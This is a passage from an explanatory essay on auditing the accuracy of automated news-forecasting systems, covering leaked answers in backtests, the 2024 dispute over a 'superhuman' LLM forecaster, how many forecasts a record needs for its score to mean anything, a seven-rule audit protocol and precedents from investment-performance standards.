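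A third leak comes from the model's training. Developers announce a cutoff date, after which the training data is supposed to contain little or nothing, but they intend it as guidance for users, not as a guarantee for researchers. Paleka and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, denied having information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. The researchers caution that the answer could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting by October. They suggest testing models only on events after their release, or at least leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff.

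A developer who trains a model on past events can create the same problem. If the training questions include who won an election, the model has a large advantage on a test question about who won the winning party's primary a few months earlier.

Finally, the model may find human forecasts of the same event. People on Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that had read the market's prices and comments could match the crowd without making its own forecast. This can happen in live tests too.

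Leaked answers to a small share of the questions can greatly improve a system's score. If a system would score 0.20 without leaks but answers 10% of the questions perfectly because of them, its score improves to 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in the autumn of 2025. Rescoring a system without the suspicious search results, as Bridgewater's researchers did, is good practice but removes only the leaks that someone recognises.

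### The 2024 dispute over a "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024, researchers linked to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released FiveThirtyNine (539), a forecasting bot that used GPT-4o and a search engine. In a report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, they said it beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. Their evidence was the backtest described earlier, in which the bot and the crowd had nearly equal scores on 177 Metaculus questions.

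Other researchers soon questioned the backtest. One searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and asked for pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked the dates stored in web pages, but this page's stored date was also from 2022. The developers had added a filter for articles containing later information, but nobody could be sure it caught them all.

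Halawi pointed out another possible leak. The developers had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, yet it had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month. One of the Metaculus questions was about that event.

Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141 (lower is better). The bot's score was almost exactly halfway between the crowd's and the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the bot and the crowd. Even if their squared errors typically differed by 0.3 on a question, an average difference of 0.054 over 324 separate questions would be more than three standard errors.

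In the new test, the claim of superhuman accuracy failed on the first large set of newer questions that an outsider tried. The test doesn't prove that leakage caused the original result, because it used different questions, on which the bot might have done worse anyway, and it was one researcher's work, posted on social media.

The public could also use the bot, and some people found strange answers. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. It also gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 basketball finals, which is impossible because all of California's teams play in the same half of the league.

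The dispute concerned 2024 models. In the live Metaculus tournaments of 2026, where later news cannot leak into the forecasts, the best bots nearly matched the professionals. The developers had claimed more than their evidence could support, but the sceptics who thought AI would need many more years were also wrong.

### How many forecasts a record needs

A system with a reported score of 0.20 may have been lucky. Suppose its true long-run score is 0.20 and an auditor wants to show that it is better than always saying 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that every forecast is 72.4% and that the events happen 72.4% of the time. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is then 0.076 when the event happens and 0.524 when it doesn't, and the average is 0.20.

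The standard deviation of these squared gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, is also 0.20. The standard error of the average over *n* independent forecasts is therefore 0.20/√n. For the 0.05 advantage over 50% to equal two standard errors,

2 × 0.20/√n = 0.05, so n = 64

A system whose long-run average score is 0.20 would have about an even chance of passing this test with 64 forecasts, because bad luck would often make its score worse. It would need about 125 forecasts for an 80% chance.

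Telling two good systems apart takes many more forecasts. Suppose that one system always states the true probability and a rival is always off by ten percentage points, giving it an expected score of 0.21.

| Comparison | Independent forecasts needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.20 against always saying 50% | 64 |
| Scores of 0.20 and 0.21 on the same questions | 320 |
| Scores of 0.20 and 0.21 on different questions | 3,200 for each system |

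Using the same questions reduces the number so much because an unexpected outcome worsens both systems' scores. On different questions, one system can score better just because its outcomes were less surprising.

World Monitor's 32 forecasts were fairly close to 50%, so their squared gaps varied less than in this example. A rough calculation from its table gives a 95% interval from about 0.16 to just under 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. But the calculation treats the 32 forecasts as separate events, and the audit found that some of them were repeats.

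Linked events reduce the amount of evidence even when no forecast is a duplicate. If a record consists of equal groups of *m* linked forecasts, and the scores within a group have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of forecasts is approximately

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, suppose an operator publishes ten forecasts about each of ten wars, and the correlation within each war is 0.5. The 100 forecasts contain about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. The operator would need about 350 forecasts grouped this way to match 64 independent forecasts.

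On an hourly dashboard, a question that stays open for a week may appear 168 times, but it has only one outcome. World Monitor now groups repeated forecasts into "families" and counts each family once when it decides whether the record is large enough. This still misses some links. In October, 42 of the 603 question texts in its records appeared in more than one family. Two differently worded forecasts about the same war are also likely to succeed or fail together.

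Asking many questions cannot make up for covering only one period. A system that guessed the winner of the 2024 US presidential election would have done well on dozens of questions about policy in 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several periods and varying the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates, so that the same election is uncertain in only one period.

World Monitor plans to publish scores again once it has at least 30 families, including at least five with events that happened and five with events that didn't. Requiring both outcomes is sensible, because a program that always forecast 0% would get a perfect score on a record made up entirely of "no" outcomes. But if squared gaps vary as much as in the earlier example, 30 families would still leave a margin of error of about 0.07, too wide to distinguish a score of 0.20 from one of 0.25.

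### A protocol for auditing the record

An audit based on seven rules would have prevented or exposed most of the faults described above.

| Rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Lodge each forecast with an outside party when publishing it | The operator can change or backdate it |
| Score the first published probability | Late revisions hide early errors |
| Count every forecast once | Misses disappear, and repeated hits improve the score |
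| Have someone independent decide the outcomes | The operator decides its own close calls |
| Report every void, with its probability and the reason | The hardest cases drop out unnoticed |
| Compare the system with a baseline chosen in advance | Easy questions look like skill |
| Give a margin of error with every score | Luck looks like skill |

An operator that sells its forecasts can register one with an outside party without revealing it. The operator runs the forecast through a standard function that produces a short code, called a hash, and sends the hash to the outside party. After the deadline, the operator reveals the forecast, and anyone can run the function again to check whether the hashes match. Changing a single digit of the forecast would produce a different hash. World Monitor now creates a hash from each forecast's identity, deadline, time, probability and resolution rule.

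A hash kept only on the operator's own server proves little, because the operator could replace both the forecast and the hash. The copy held elsewhere also has to cover the complete list of forecasts. Otherwise, an operator could submit one forecast of 10% and another of 90% for the same event, then reveal whichever turned out better. Sending an outside party one hash of each day's full list, along with the number of forecasts on it, would prevent this.

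Scoring the first probability protects readers who acted on it, but it ignores useful updates. Forecasting researchers have proposed ways to account for time. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that a forecast of an industry's sales that is accurate to within 1% is better if made a year ahead than five days ahead. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score, in which accuracy matters more as time passes. A simpler addition would be to score the forecast that was current on fixed dates, such as 30 and seven days before the deadline, so that the operator couldn't choose which update to count.

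A full count of forecasts includes those the operator chose not to display. World Monitor's panel omits forecasts below 10%, so viewers see a more alarming set than the system produces. If an operator withdraws a subject because nobody can check its forecasts, it should report how many it removed, since deleting them makes the void rate look better.

The independent resolver needs the evidence as well as the published answer, so operators would have to save news articles and data for longer than World Monitor's two weeks. Some of that material is licensed, which is why World Monitor keeps its full archive private. An auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

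World Monitor aims to void fewer than 15% of its forecasts. That would be a great improvement, but its average score would still be uncertain. If 15% were voided and the other 85% scored 0.20, the average across all forecasts could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.32. The audit should therefore also publish the probabilities given in the voided forecasts.

For the baseline, an auditor could use the frequency of similar events in earlier years. The AI Weather Quest uses a similar baseline. According to *Evaluation System*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), it compares each AI forecast with one that gives a 20% chance to each fifth of the historical range. An auditor should also compare a news system with a rule that predicts no change, and with the market price where there is one. World Monitor now compares its score with the score from always forecasting the share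 of events that actually happened. This test is slightly harsh, because nobody knew the share beforehand, but it's far more informative than a comparison with always forecasting 50%.

A good way to calculate a score's margin of error is to draw whole groups of linked forecasts at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on a few events. Drawing single forecasts instead would treat ten correct forecasts about the same war as ten independent successes.

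The operator should also not choose when to publish its score. A company that checks the score every week and announces it after a good run will exaggerate its skill, even if every forecast is in the record. World Monitor's software will lift the audit notice automatically when the record reaches the minimum size. Staff can extend the audit, but no setting lets them end it early.

Automated systems are also hard to audit because their developers keep changing them. A three-year record may include forecasts from a dozen language models, several of them no longer in use. An auditor should report results by version, although each version may have too few forecasts to support firm conclusions. World Monitor now records which version of its code produced each forecast. For forecasts that come from fixed rules, it can also rerun the old version on the saved data and check that it produces the same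 probability. It can't do this for probabilities from an LLM, which may give a different answer each time, so it stores the original output.

### Who could run the audit

The operator has the best access to its data, but also the strongest reason to grade its own forecasts generously. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company, has graded its annual forecasts for years. Harnagel (2017), in *How Grading Our Work Makes Us Better Forecasters*, calls this "perhaps the most necessary thing we do as a company". The results show how hard it is to grade forecasts that have no probabilities or written resolution criteria.

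Stratfor's *Grading Our 2020 Annual Forecast as 2021 Approaches* (2020) reports "quite a few hits and just a handful of misses" for the first year of the pandemic. The company had expected American policy to be a main cause of economic weakness, and it later suggested that COVID-19 could count as one of the "other risks" it had mentioned. It judged its forecast for the German economy right about the result but wrong about the cause. These explanations resemble the excuses that Philip Tetlock heard from experts.

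Self-grading isn't always generous, though. Stratfor forecast that Argentina would default on much of its debt in 2020, and Argentina defaulted that May. Stratfor called the forecast a "hit, miss, and wait and see" because the government later reached a deal with its creditors. Under a written rule, it would have been a plain hit. The company also listed important events it had missed, such as the growth of the insurgency in northern Mozambique.

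Weather services grade their own forecasts more convincingly than news-forecasting systems do. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts publishes a detailed report on its forecasts every year, and outsiders can compare the forecasts with temperature and rainfall records that the centre doesn't control. News forecasters rarely have such a neutral record to check against.

A forecasting contest such as a Metaculus tournament removes most of the operator's discretion, because the organiser writes the questions and judges the outcomes. But it only tests the forecasts entered in it. An operator could enter a slow, expensive version of its system and give readers a cheaper one, or do well on the contest's questions while publishing poor forecasts about other subjects. A contest result can support an audit of the published record but can't replace that audit.

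An independent company could grade the forecasts that readers see. ForecastWatch has done this for weather since 2003. Its founder, Eric Floehr, explains in Meteorological Technology International's *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark* that weather companies check their own accuracy using different stations, measures and periods, so customers can't compare the results.

In August 2026 ForecastWatch announced its first annual accuracy awards. It gives each provider a score from 0 to 100 so that different kinds of forecast can be compared. No error scores 100, the median error from 2021 to 2024 scores 72, and the error at the 90th percentile scores 40. ForecastWatch froze this scale, so a rising score means that the forecasts improved. It will label any change to the scale as a new version. A news benchmark with a frozen scale could avoid unexplained changes like the one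 on ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' results got worse without any new forecasts. However, news questions vary more from year to year than temperatures do.

Floehr's account includes design mistakes that a news auditor could easily repeat. An earlier version of his scoring averaged each provider's ranks on several measures. In about 44% of the combined categories, the winner had a lower accuracy score than a provider it beat. He also tried to set the bottom of the scale with a simple rule that the weather will stay the same, but the rule beat some of the professional forecasts, especially for wind.

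Independent graders also make errors. In May 2026, ForecastWatch's "best" American forecast of high temperatures 14 days ahead came from a provider with only 43 forecasts, while those with full coverage had more than 26,000. ForecastWatch has since changed its rule and corrected its past benchmarks. A provider now needs at least 1,000 scored forecasts and a result for every day in the period to qualify for the awards. The company also discloses smaller changes, such as a correction for the height of mountain stations.

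In its announcements, ForecastWatch writes to forecasters about "your own accuracy data", so some of the companies it grades are evidently its customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. A published method and a fixed scale reduce the risk of favouritism, because they would make a favour to one customer easier to spot.

Grading news forecasts would also take longer than grading weather forecasts. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per outcome. At that rate, checking 500 forecasts a month would take about 108 hours. Checking a random fifth of them would take about 22 hours, which a small team could manage.

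### The precedent of investment performance

Investment managers, like forecasters, are tempted to advertise their successes and leave out their failures. The industry's main response is the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), published by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The standards require firms to combine portfolios with similar strategies into a "composite" and report its average return (CFA Institute, 2021). According to IFT World's *Introduction to the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS)*, the composite must include every fee-paying portfolio the firm manages at its own discretion under the strategy, so that the firm can't show only the best ones.

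A forecasting company could do the same by reporting on all its bots together, including those it has shut down. The best bot's score can be much better than the score for the whole group. Suppose ten bots each have a true Brier score of 0.20 and answer separate sets of 100 questions, with squared gaps as variable as in the earlier example. On average, luck alone would give the best bot a score of about 0.17.

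GIPS firms also can't choose which potential clients see the results. Training material from CFA Society Los Angeles (January 2026) quotes this rule and describes the standards as voluntary. A firm can hire an independent verifier to review its procedures for measuring performance, according to CFA Institute's *The GIPS Standards and the Benefits of Verification* (2013). The verifier looks at the whole firm, not just a favoured fund, but good procedures don't guarantee that every reported number is right. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards for Firms* (2019) mentions a separate "performance examination" for closer scrutiny.

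A procedural review of an automated forecasting system would have to include actual outcomes. World Monitor's written procedure was sound in July, but its software carried it out incorrectly.

American law goes further than GIPS. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on investment advisers' advertising in 1961 and replaced it with a broader one in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). The new rule covered 15,555 advisers in September 2023, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 206(4)-1*. Advisers who advertise a portfolio's returns generally have to include results for one, five and ten years, which makes it harder to pick a flattering period. Anyone who advertises the results of part of a portfolio must also provide, or offer to provide, the results of the whole.

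Under the same rule, a backtest counts as "hypothetical performance". *The New Marketing Rule Part 6* says this category covers projected returns and the results of applying a strategy to past data from a time when nobody was using it. Advisers may show such results only to people who can analyse them and understand their limits. A similar rule for forecasting companies would stop them presenting a backtest to the general public as a track record.

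No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require the operator of an automated news-forecasting system to keep or publish a track record or submit to an audit. The SEC's rule applies to investment advisers, so it doesn't cover a dashboard that forecasts wars and elections. It may not even cover share-price forecasts in an ordinary publication, because the US Supreme Court decided in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the law behind the rule does not apply to publishers of genuine newsletters that give no personal advice.

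General consumer law offers some protection. A company that invents an accuracy figure to sell subscriptions could be breaking American rules against deceptive advertising. But those rules don't require it to publish a figure, and they are poorly suited to deciding whether a void rate of 74% makes a Brier score misleading. A law requiring news publishers to score their predictions would also face serious free-speech objections.

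Large customers can demand an audit without waiting for a law. A newspaper, insurer or ministry that buys forecasts could write the seven rules into its contract and pay an outside firm to check a sample. Readers of a free dashboard lack that bargaining power, so they can only look for the number of forecasts, the void rate and the baseline before taking a score seriously.
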